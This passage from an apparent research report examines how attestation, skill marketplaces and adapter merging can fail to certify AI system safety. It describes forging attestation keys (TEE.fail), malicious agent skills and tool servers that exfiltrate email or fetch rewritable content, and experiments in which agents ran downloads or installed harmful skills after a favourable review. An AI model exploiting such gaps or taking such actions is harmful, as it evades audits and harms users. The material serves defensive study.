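Laminator assumes that the TEE works and that its attestation keys stay secret, which Duddu and colleagues regard as the hardware maker's responsibility. They also say that an attestation covers the computation and not its quality. If a developer attests that it trained a model with differential privacy, a technique that limits what the model can reveal about any one person's data, the attestation confirms that the training code ran, but the code could still have a bug that removes the protection.

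Chantasantitam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Laminator, extended the idea to language models on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their main difficulty was that training data may not fit into the TEE's memory. If the TEE hashed a dataset on disk and read it again later, the server's owner could swap records in between. Their system therefore hashes each record at the moment it uses it, and multiplies the results together:

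H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The multiplication uses a finite number system, so H stays the same length however many records there are. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so H is the same even if training reads the records in random order. Each record's hash includes its position number, which reveals whether anyone has swapped two records.

For three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, attestation took up between 0.9 and 11.2 per cent of the total time of an MMLU test. The higher figures are for test data read from disk in this way. The system can also attest a quantisation by signing the hashes of the original weights, the settings and the quantised copy together. Attestation took 39 seconds of a 13.5-minute conversion of Llama-3.1-8B. A publisher of quantised models could use it to provide the missing evidence that the file people run was made from the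 developer's weights, without anyone having to repeat the conversion.

### Attestable Audits: from the test to the user

Laminator provides separate facts and leaves readers to combine them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure that starts with an auditor's test and ends with a user's conversation:

1. The auditor agrees the test code and test data with a regulator.
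2. A TEE starts and publishes an attestation that includes a new public key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, and each uses the key to send encrypted material that only this TEE can read. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test.
3. The TEE runs the test and signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The signed result goes into a transparency log.
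4. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches the signed result from the log and loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the TEE stops.
5. The user sends an encrypted prompt to that TEE. The answer comes back with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The developer never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The user gets a signed link to the audited model, whereas statistical audits of hosted models only indicate which model is probably running, based on its answers. If the model does something harmful despite a good score, the user can also show a regulator the attested answer as evidence that the audit missed something.

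The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, without access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), toxic conversations and summarising.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
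| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, 16-bit | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

With the TEE, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with TEEs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Results from Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that this estimate may be too high, although they compared their system with a machine that was already running a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues also note that GPU TEEs could not yet span several cards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that encrypts the links between cards, which should allow audits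 of much larger models.

An optional quantisation step weakens the procedure's main guarantee. Because the TEE has little memory, a developer can have it quantise the model and audit the smaller copy, then deploy the full model. Schnabl and colleagues consider the copy's audit "a valid approximation". In their tests, the copy scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model, though a different text-length limit may explain part of the gap. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. But Kaya found that some 4-bit copies refuse noticeably more or fewer harmful requests than their originals. A user of the full model would have a genuine attestation of another version's score, much as people who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick had read about a rating that belonged to another version.

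A developer might also repeat an audit until it gets a good score. The three 4-bit set-ups in the table ran the same model, but their MMLU scores differ by up to four points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how the model picks words. Their threat model excludes an attacker who blocks messages, so a developer that controls the server could presumably keep the worse results from reaching the log. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and treating a missing result as a failure.

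Users of the largest cloud services can't yet follow the last two steps. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer TEE-protected inference through their interfaces, although both companies sell TEEs for other purposes.

### True scores, different systems

If the hardware is sound, an attested benchmark result shows that specific code gave a specific model a specific score on specific data. A reader who concludes that the deployed system is safe also assumes that the benchmark measures the harm that matters and that the deployed system behaves like the tested model. The first assumption depends on the design of the test, which cryptography cannot check.

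Suppose an insurer builds a customer service chatbot on a model that gave toxic answers to 2 per cent of an auditor's prompts. The insurer uses exactly the audited weights, so the hash matches.

- The insurer adds a system prompt that tells the model to match the customer's tone. Abusive customers now get abusive answers. The model never had this instruction during the test.
- The insurer gives the model a tool that looks up claims. The model can now disclose one customer's medical history to another in perfectly polite language, which a test for toxic answers would not notice.
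- The auditor's test code included a filter that removed nine in ten toxic answers, so the attested rate was 0.2 per cent. The insurer leaves the filter out, and its customers get toxic answers ten times as often as the score suggests.

The attested score remains true in each case but is no longer informative about the chatbot. A customer could discover the missing filter by studying the test code, but few will. Chantasantitam and colleagues' benchmark attestation includes the hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score, but has no separate entry for a system prompt, tool or filter.

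The technology would allow an auditor to attest more. The test could run on the composite, with one hash that covers the weights, system prompt, tool definitions, filter and settings, and the serving TEE could refuse to start if any of them had changed. Laminator can attest anything that a Python program can compute, and Duddu and colleagues suggest "ecosystem cards" for combinations of several models, though they did not build them. But every edit to the system prompt would require a new test, and many companies edit their prompts often. A tool's definition can also stay the same while the database or website behind it changes. Attesting the composite seems practical for a chatbot with a stable prompt and a few internal tools, but for an agent that browses the web, the hash would leave out much of what determines its behaviour.

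### TEE.fail

All of this depends on the attestation key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to a server. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they had extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including in some cases attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status". It reported no sign of the attack being used outside research.

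An attacker who has an attestation key from an Intel processor can sign any report. The signature is valid, the key's certificates lead to Intel, and the attacker can fill in the expected measurement and the verifier's challenge. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that even a machine with another company's processor could then pass as protected by Intel's technology. The attacker could also sign an attested benchmark result that pairs the hash of any model with any score, without running the test.

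The researchers also defeated the check on NVIDIA's GPUs, without needing a key from the GPU. The GPU's report confirms that a genuine card is running in its protected mode, but the report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. The researchers presented a valid report from a GPU in one computer as the report of another. The verifier accepted both a forged processor report and a genuine GPU report, while the user's conversation with a language model could run on hardware with no protection.

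Normally, the software inside the protected virtual machine connects the two reports. It sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and would detect if the card at the other end could not complete it. The verifier relies on the processor's report alone to confirm that this software is running. An attacker who can forge that report may not be running the software at all, and nothing in the GPU's report would reveal the substitution. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, accordingly describes the processor as the "trust anchor" for the GPU.

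TEE.fail combines two of the four gaps. The attacker has compromised the signer, and the attestation report describes a different GPU from the one in use.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. The companies' position is consistent, because they designed these TEEs mainly to resist software attackers, such as an intruder who has taken over a server's operating system, and the TEE.fail attack does not help that intruder.

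Researchers in this field reply that physical access is a realistic threat. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop a related attack called Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and says an attack would leave no trace. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents TEEs as a response to people's loss of control over data they upload to other people's servers. If that is their purpose, excluding attacks by anyone who can open the server is a large exception.

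For audits, the researchers have the better argument. A regulator that checks an attested safety score is worried about the developer, who has the strongest motive to forge the score and may own the server. The vendors' promise better suits a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider, because such a company is probably worried about hackers and the promise covers most of what it needs.

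The proposals for attested results treat this risk differently. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. TEE.fail shows that this is unsafe on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which Schnabl and colleagues name as alternatives to Amazon's TEE. Their prototype is less exposed because Amazon keeps the machines in its own data centres, but users have to trust Amazon to both design and operate the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues, writing after TEE.fail, explicitly exclude swapped GPUs and attacks on the memory connection from their threat model.

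### Which remedies address which failure

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that a complete fix would require new processors that encrypt memory differently, and concludes that waiting for them is not realistic as of 2026. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that detects changes to memory. This helps against some physical attacks, but TEE.fail works by reading memory. AMD has acted on a threat it considers out of scope. From December 2025, it released mitigations for a different flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

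In the meantime, verifiers can ask for more evidence, most obviously a binding between the processor's report and the GPU's. Some systems already check the two together, and C8s puts both into one combined report for each server, but combining the reports does not show that they came from the same machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system links them more strongly. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys at startup, and the processor's report records this exchange.

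That binding protects against a dishonest server owner who substitutes an unprotected GPU but can't forge the processor's report. It would not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker with the processor's key could forge a record of an exchange that never took place. If NVIDIA's report also identified the session, a borrowed report would no longer match, and the attacker would need a genuine protected GPU in the session. Even then, the attacker could read the user's prompts as they passed through the fake virtual machine on their way to the GPU. *PRA-TLS* (2026) binds two TEEs on the same machine by checking that both derive the same secret key, which exposes a report relayed from elsewhere. This too assumes that attackers can't extract the key.

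Knowing who operates the machine is more useful against forged processor reports. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out, four months before TEE.fail, that attestation identifies a genuine platform but gives no details of its surroundings. Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds this information. An organisation reads each of its processors' unique identifiers from data signed by the manufacturer and issues its own key certificate for that identifier. After the usual attestation, the verifier checks that the processor in the report is on the organisation's list.

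An attacker who steals a key from a processor at home can still forge reports, but the manufacturer's key certificate ties that key to the identifier of the attacker's processor, which is not on the list. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. Several other schemes have the same aim:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements of who owns a machine, for Intel processors only. Intel already supplies software for them, and Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, have drafted a common format.
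- AMD can issue attestation keys that identify a particular cloud provider.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a joint public register that links processors to physical locations. Adding a machine requires evidence, such as a visit by a member, and a majority vote.

These schemes move the trust from the processor to the operator. They don't help if an employee at a listed site carries out the attack, or if someone tampered with the machine before delivery. They also help little when the operator is under suspicion, because a developer that runs its own data centre could truthfully certify that it owns a server and then attack that server to forge a safety score. A regulator should therefore require that attested audits run on machines whose operator is independent of the developer. The Alliance's register comes closest to this because outsiders visit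 to confirm where a machine is, but a visit doesn't show what happens there afterwards.

Revocation covers only keys already known to be compromised. Intel publishes revocation lists that verifiers can consult, but someone must first discover and report the theft, and the vendor may take time to act. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation withdraw a machine itself, which is quicker and also covers machines it has sold. Intel's ownership statements are weaker here because the draft by Bronk and colleagues has no built-in way to revoke them and relies on expiry dates. The draft recommends short validity periods, but Intel's own tool defaults to five years, so a server sold after one year could still count as the original owner's for another four.

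Revoking a key also casts doubt on every benchmark result signed with it. A log entry from before the theft would still be good evidence, but if the attack left no trace, the auditor couldn't tell when the theft happened and would have to repeat the tests on another machine.

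## Agent skills that pass their checks one at a time

An AI agent changes more often than a chatbot because its users keep adding skills to it. Someone may install one skill that summarises documents and another that posts messages, written by unrelated developers, and the agent then uses both in the same session. Marketplaces usually check each skill separately, but a skill can change after its check, and two skills that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together.

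### How agents load skills and connect to tool servers

A skill's instructions are written in ordinary language, normally in a text file called SKILL.md. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent reads this text into its context, the text that the model sees, and follows the instructions, giving them roughly the same authority as a user's request.

A tool server connects an agent to an outside service, such as an email account or a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools and the input each one takes, but it doesn't have to list what else it can do. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that a server that offers file search may also run any command on the machine, and that nothing in the protocol would reveal this.

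The best-documented marketplace is ClawHub, which serves an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In early 2026, publishers could list a skill there without a review or a signature, and researchers found that 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub then began to screen skills with the malware service VirusTotal and a code scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that these checks had not blocked. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them even though it used the same lure as more than 300 known malicious skills. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening.

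Tool servers may get even less scrutiny. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) describes a test in which the firm OX Security submitted a malicious sample to eleven MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. The paper also says that agent marketplaces have none of the signing and provenance controls that npm has built. That is slightly too strong, since NVIDIA signs its own skills, but it seems true of most agent marketplaces.

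### The Postmark imitation

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to it published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, which let agents send email through Postmark. Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, says the developer copied the code from a genuine Postmark project of the same name. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

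Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A public database of malicious packages listed the harmful version a day later (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer then deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't protect people who had already installed it. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads.

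Koi's description of a tool that developers had come to trust as part of their daily routine looks exaggerated. The Hacker News dates the package's upload to 15 September, and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the harmful update to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for two days.

Someone who had inspected version 1.0.15 and found it harmless would have been right, but only about that version. Anyone who accepted updates automatically soon ran a different one. The remedy is a lock file with the approved version's hash, as PyPI recommended after the attack on LiteLLM. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, writes such files for skills. Checking the publisher's identity would have worked even better here, because it would have rejected the harmless versions too.

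### The skill that 26,000 agents loaded

A lock file can't help if the package stays the same and something it depends on changes. In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported that it had demonstrated this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which it put on a popular marketplace and promoted with an Instagram advertisement. According to Badlani and Bansal, every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that the skill contained no malicious code but depended on an outside page that AIR could rewrite after the scan. AIR says that the skill collected only the user's email address and that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, though a security firm has a reason to prefer a large number.

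An audit record from 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), gives a skill of that name the result "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE". The record describes the skill's references to outside documentation as a standard setup procedure. If this was AIR's skill, as seems likely, the scanner detected the weak point and classified it as normal. Such references usually are normal, so the problem is hard to fix with a stricter scanner.

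A signature on the package would have stayed valid after AIR changed the page. The scanners' verdict was arguably right about the package, but users took it to cover everything the agent would read.

Unit 42 found the same weakness in money-radar, a skill that offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Before each answer, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could therefore change what agents recommended at any time after installation.

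Bhardwaj acknowledges that inspecting a skill before installation can't cover what it fetches later. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with its documentation, which would catch a hidden connection but not a declared one. Copying the outside content into the package is safer because the scan and the hash then both cover it, but the user has to approve every update. This doesn't work for content that has to be current, such as prices. For such content, no check at installation is enough, and somebody has to monitor what the agent does.

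### One skill reads, the other sends

The first section described two programs that could leak customer records only together. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such pairs occur among real skills. They describe each skill by which of eight permissions it uses, such as reading files, sending data out or starting programs, and they have ten rules that each forbid a combination. One rule forbids reading files together with sending data out. Let F = {read, send}, and let Cap(X) be the permissions of X, which may be one skill or a whole set of them. Then:

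X breaks the rule ⇔ F ⊆ Cap(X)

Suppose that skill A is a research assistant that only reads files, and skill B is a helper that only contacts an online service.

- Cap(A) = {read}, so A passes.
- Cap(B) = {send}, so B passes.
- An agent with both installed has Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) = {read, send}, so the pair breaks the rule.

A marketplace that applies this rule to every skill it lists will correctly approve each of A and B. It never examines them together, because they are combined only on the user's computer.

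Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 skills that their program found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. Most of the download failures they could trace came from faults in their own tools. Of the skills they obtained, 869 broke at least one rule on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of these pairs (22.25 per cent) broke a rule together.

The researchers stress that this greatly overstates the danger. Their program looks for patterns in the text, so it may count "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses keys. They sampled 200 of the program's hits, 20 for each rule. Two language models suggested a verdict on each hit, and a person made the final decision. Weighted by how common each rule's hits were, 18.2 per cent were real risks. For reading files and sending data out, by far the most common combination, only 2 of the 20 hits were real. The researchers'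 best estimate is that about 4 per cent of the pairs are risky, though this depends on the judgement of one reviewer who had already seen the models' answers.

Ten skills make 45 pairs, so at a rate of 4 per cent, someone who picked ten of the 651 skills at random could expect one or two risky pairs. People don't pick at random, though, and someone who wants help with documents and email may be more likely than average to choose both a reader and a sender.

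The 869 skills that failed alone are a bigger problem for most users. Only 18 per cent of possible pairs from the sample consist of two skills that each pass, so someone with several ClawHub skills probably already has one that breaks a rule by itself, at least by this program's generous standard. Checking combinations is mainly useful to organisations that already reject such skills.

Wang and colleagues wrote a check that runs when a skill is installed. It adds the new skill's permissions to those already present and looks for forbidden combinations that were not there before. It blocks the most serious and warns about the rest, in less than a millisecond. But it would mostly block harmless pairs, because no more than a quarter of the hits in the human review were real for the combinations that lead to a block. Better information about what skills do would help more than better rules. Ordinary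 access-management software doesn't solve this problem either. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that it wasn't designed to evaluate combinations of tool permissions as an agent works.

### What agents did with the pairs

A risky pair of skills causes harm only if an agent uses the pair in the risky way. Wang and colleagues tested selected pairs and do not report what share of all flagged pairs led to attempts. In 81 trials with short descriptions of paired permissions, three Claude models attempted the forbidden action 17 times (21 per cent). None of these attempts occurred in the 27 trials in which the instruction was hidden in other material.

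They also used the real text of 13 pairs, all including a popular note-taking skill, and asked the agent outright to download a file and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to do so in all 39 trials, though in three it only issued the download command. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4 never tried. In a later test with three of the pairs, Opus 4.7 issued the download command in eight of nine trials but never tried to run the file.

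A control experiment showed that these results are weak evidence about the effect of combining skills. The researchers gave the same request to six models from other companies and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with the risky pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination determines what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it. The claim about combinations is doubtful for the trials with Claude, because the agent had a command line and the researchers had switched off its permission prompts, so it could have downloaded and run a file whichever skills it had. Rules about skills' permissions restrict an agent only if the software around it withholds every permission that no installed skill has.

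Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, mostly avoided open requests for harm. They gave agents tasks in a simulated environment and counted a trial as harmful only if something in that environment changed. They tested three ways in which one skill's output can affect what happens next:

| Mechanism | Comparison | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | A skill that acts, alone and then with a skill that finds targets for it | 1.4% and 33.6% |
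| Trust transfer | A request to install a harmful skill, without and then with a favourable security review | 1.1% and 83.9% |
| Authorisation confusion | A risky request with unrelated context, with related context, and with a skill's non-binding advice | 15.7%, 27.0% and 34.0% |

The capability-flow experiment is the closest to the pair of reader and sender. It covered 150 cases and nine models, and results varied widely between models. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5 per cent of trials. The figure for single skills is low partly because a trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on it. The 33.6 per cent figure is still informative because nobody had told the agents to connect the two skills in a harmful way.

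Trust transfer had the largest effect. After a favourable review, four of the five models installed the harmful skill more than 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 25 per cent of the time. The agents mistook a review for permission to do whatever came next, as people do with certificates. This is a weaker example of harmless parts that combine badly, because the installed skill was harmful in itself and a good scan of that skill alone could have stopped it.

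In the authorisation experiment, most of the increase came before any second skill was involved. Adding an ordinary description of a related task raised the figure from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent, and advice from another skill added a further 7 points.

The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that a risky pair of skills doesn't make models more willing to obey a harmful request, and Xie and colleagues found that models sometimes use two skills together in harmful ways during ordinary work. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, found that public skills can behave maliciously together even when each has passed its own check. None of the three studies shows how often this happens to real users.

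### What survives combination

Bhardwaj seems to contradict these studies. SkillFortify compares the permissions that a skill declares with those its code appears to use. Bhardwaj proves that if SkillFortify finds no violation, no operation in the code exceeds the declared permissions. Bhardwaj also argues that two skills with this property, called confinement, keep it when combined.

Both claims are right, because they concern different properties. Let D be the permissions that a skill declares and U those that it uses. Then:

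U_A ⊆ D_A and U_B ⊆ D_B ⇒ U_A ∪ U_B ⊆ D_A ∪ D_B

F ⊈ D_A and F ⊈ D_B ⇏ F ⊈ D_A ∪ D_B

The first line is confinement, meaning that every permission in use belongs to a skill that declared it. This stays true when another skill is installed. The second line, the rule against holding both permissions, fails for the research assistant and the helper. Each stays within what it declared, but together they give the agent both permissions.

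Companies face this problem in their accounts departments, where the person who approves an invoice should not also pay it. If a company gives both jobs to one person, the job descriptions are still accurate, but the safeguard of having two people involved is gone. An agent with both skills is in that person's position.

Bhardwaj recognises the limit and leaves the effects of installing skills together to future work. SkillFortify lets an organisation list the permissions it allows and reject any skill that needs a permission not on the list. But it applies the list to each skill separately, so it can rule out the dangerous pair only by banning file reading or outside connections for every skill.

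Confinement also depends on how the agent behaves, because the proof covers only operations in the skills' own code. A model can use the agent's other tools in ways that no skill's code contains. Holding the agent to the declared permissions requires checking each action as it happens. Bhardwaj describes a mechanism for this but has not built it.

### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a system that checks actions as they happen and asks a person for approval less often when there is better evidence about a skill. The system distinguishes actions that the software can undo, such as a file change held in memory, from irreversible ones, such as sending an email or making a payment. A skill's verification level determines which irreversible actions need a person's approval.

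| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None beyond a valid signature | All |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared permissions | Those outside the declared permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | The same, and the software stops the session if its log doesn't match what happened |
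| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared permissions | The same as for Tested |

The system loads only skills with a valid signature, but a signature alone leaves a skill at the lowest level. As with a model, the signature does not show how the skill behaves. For the second level, the signer has to read the skill and make a specific claim about its behaviour. As with any auditor, the reliability of that claim depends on how careful the signer is.

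In the test for the third level, several agents with destructive instructions work on a set of files. Afterwards, every change to the files must match an action that the log records as approved and completed, and every such entry must match a change. This catches actions that bypassed approval or affected the wrong file. Metere lists what the test misses, including harmful content written to the right file and an agent that reads data and quietly passes it on. The reader and the sender could together do something very close to the second.

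The highest level doesn't solve this either. Metere at first called it aspirational, then set out a way to reach it in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026). One program analyses the skill's scripts, and another rejects any tool request from the model that falls outside the declared permissions. Together they establish confinement for one skill at a time. Suppose the research assistant and the helper both reach the top level, and the agent reads a confidential contract with one and sends it out with the other. Both actions are within the declared permissions, so the levels would not lead the system to consult anyone. However, the system also attaches a sensitivity label to data, and it could stop the contract if it checked the label before anything left the machine.

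### The cost of asking

Metere argues that asking a person about every irreversible action fails in practice because busy people start to approve everything. The policy looks like the safest one, and it would cover both changed skills and bad combinations. Suppose an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful. The person would see one harmful request every 25 working days on average, among 999 harmless ones that look much the same. Badlani and Bansal cite a survey of 1,450 practitioners in which 63 per cent of security alerts go unaddressed on a typical day. Approval requests are harder to ignore than alerts because the agent waits for an answer, but the quickest way to get it working again is to say yes.

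One careful verification replaces many hurried decisions, but someone has to repeat it for every new version. The Postmark imitation went through sixteen versions, possibly within three days. A marketplace could spread the cost of verifying a popular skill across thousands of users, but a company may find it cheaper to go without an obscure skill than to verify it.

For combinations, Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one that can send them out. With the research assistant and the helper, the user would get one question, when a particular file was about to leave. This is a much better use of attention than 40 routine requests. However, the software has to keep track of where data came from, even after the model has summarised or translated it. Running the two skills in separate sessions that share no files is cruder but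 more reliable. The user then has to transfer anything the second skill needs by hand, and so sees what it is.

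## Adapters and training data that are harmless apart

An adapter is a small file of weight changes that software loads on top of a base model, for instance to improve its answers to medical questions. It changes the model itself, unlike an agent skill, which adds text and tools around the model. People share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face, and a user can load several at once.

### Why the base model's signature still verifies

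Most adapters use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large matrices. For each matrix that it changes, a LoRA adapter contains two thin matrices, B and A, and their product is the change. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536 numbers to change it. With n adapters loaded, the computer works with these effective weights:

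W_eff = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + … + λₙBₙAₙ

W is the signed base model, and each λ sets how strongly an adapter applies. Adapters don't change the files that contain W, so the developer's signature verifies with any set of adapters, even though the model behaves differently with each set. If someone saves the merged weights, W_eff, as a new file, the developer's signature doesn't cover it, just as it doesn't cover a quantised copy.

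Signing each adapter would show who made it, but not what it does when combined with the others. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, write that adapters need to be cryptographically bound to their base model, and that current attestation systems cannot cover the combination while still allowing its parts to be checked efficiently. A deployer could partly address this with ordinary model signing by putting the base model, the adapters and a file of their strengths in one directory and signing it as a single model. Test results could then refer to one hash for the whole combination.

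### Adapters that don't fit their base

Some public adapters fail much simpler checks. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measured how much of its earlier ability a model loses when a user merges several adapters by adding their changes into its weights. Two of the six candidate adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were unsuitable. One was described as specialising in code but contained almost no changes. The other's web page advertised it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3, an earlier model with the same architecture.

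The researchers propose two checks before any merge:

1. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must be exactly the one in use.
2. The adapter must make a real change. Its total norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared weight changes, must exceed 1. The nearly empty adapter scored 0.02, and the four that passed scored between 1.07 and 16.62.

Aharon and colleagues tested how much the unsuitable adapters mattered by merging different sets of adapters and evaluating each result on GSM8K, a collection of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

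| Adapters merged | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four that passed | 61.5% |
| The same four and the nearly empty one | 61.2% |
| The same four and the one for the wrong base | 38.1% |
| Two that passed and both that failed | 49.1% |

The last row shows the set of adapters the researchers had before their audit. With that set, merging appeared to lower performance by 21.7 points, but with four suitable adapters the drop was 9.2. The unaudited set therefore inflated the drop by 12.4 points in this experiment (the paper's summary gives about 10), and nearly all of that came from the adapter for the wrong base model. Researchers who skip these checks may blame a merging method for damage caused by one misplaced file.

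This finding concerns the quality of measurements and does not imply that anyone meant harm. The adapter for Llama 3 may work well on Llama 3. But an adapter built to do harm could pass both checks, which Aharon and colleagues treat as a separate safety problem.

They also sampled 80 adapters from searches for two models, and only six passed. Most of the failures were adapters for another version of the model and may suit people who use that version, so the problem is smaller than the pass rate suggests. The norm threshold may also reject adapters that work. The adapter that scored 1.07 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.3 points on its own, so one that scored 0.9 would not necessarily be empty.

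A quick test of behaviour would not have replaced the first check, because on ten short prompts the adapter for the wrong base changed the model's output about as much as the suitable ones did. Comparing two names takes almost no time, so a site that hosts adapters could do it at upload and flag any page that contradicts the adapter's configuration file.

### What happens when suitable adapters combine

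Together, the four suitable adapters still lowered the model's GSM8K score by 9.2 points, but testing each one alone would have revealed the risk. The mathematics and general-language adapters each lowered the score by about 5 points and the code adapter by about 2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6, which adds up to a loss of 10.6 points. At half strength, the same four adapters left the score almost unchanged, at 70.5 per cent.

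Other combinations are less predictable. Research from 2026 found adapters that behave safely alone but unsafely together, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour absent from all their parts. Merging can also severely reduce ability. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports an average drop of 20 points after merging standard LoRA adapters, and 5 points for adapters trained with a method that limits interference.

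Merging does not readily create new abilities, though. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied adapters that let one model answer questions about another model's internal activity. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time at extracting a word that the other model was hiding. No merge of two adapters that had each learned one of the tasks succeeded more than 12.6 per cent of the time.

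Their more worrying result came from experiments with adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice. These adapters also made the model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they mixed in a benign adapter, the broad misalignment usually faded faster than the bad advice. In one model, when the benign adapter made up 40 per cent of the mixture, 10 per cent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 per cent of the bad medical advice. A company that tested only general behaviour could easily conclude that merging had solved the problem.

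The same dilution can weaken a safety adapter. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the worst result after a merge as well as the average. A good average could hide the loss of the one behaviour the adapter was meant to provide.

### Too many combinations for a registry

A registry with 100 adapters for the same base model could test each one, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

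Pairs: (100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950

Triples: (100 × 99 × 98) / 6 = 161,700

At ten minutes each on one machine, testing the pairs would take about 34 days and testing the triples more than three years. If users can load each adapter at either full or half strength, each pair produces four composites and each triple produces eight. The registry would also have to test each new adapter with all the existing ones.

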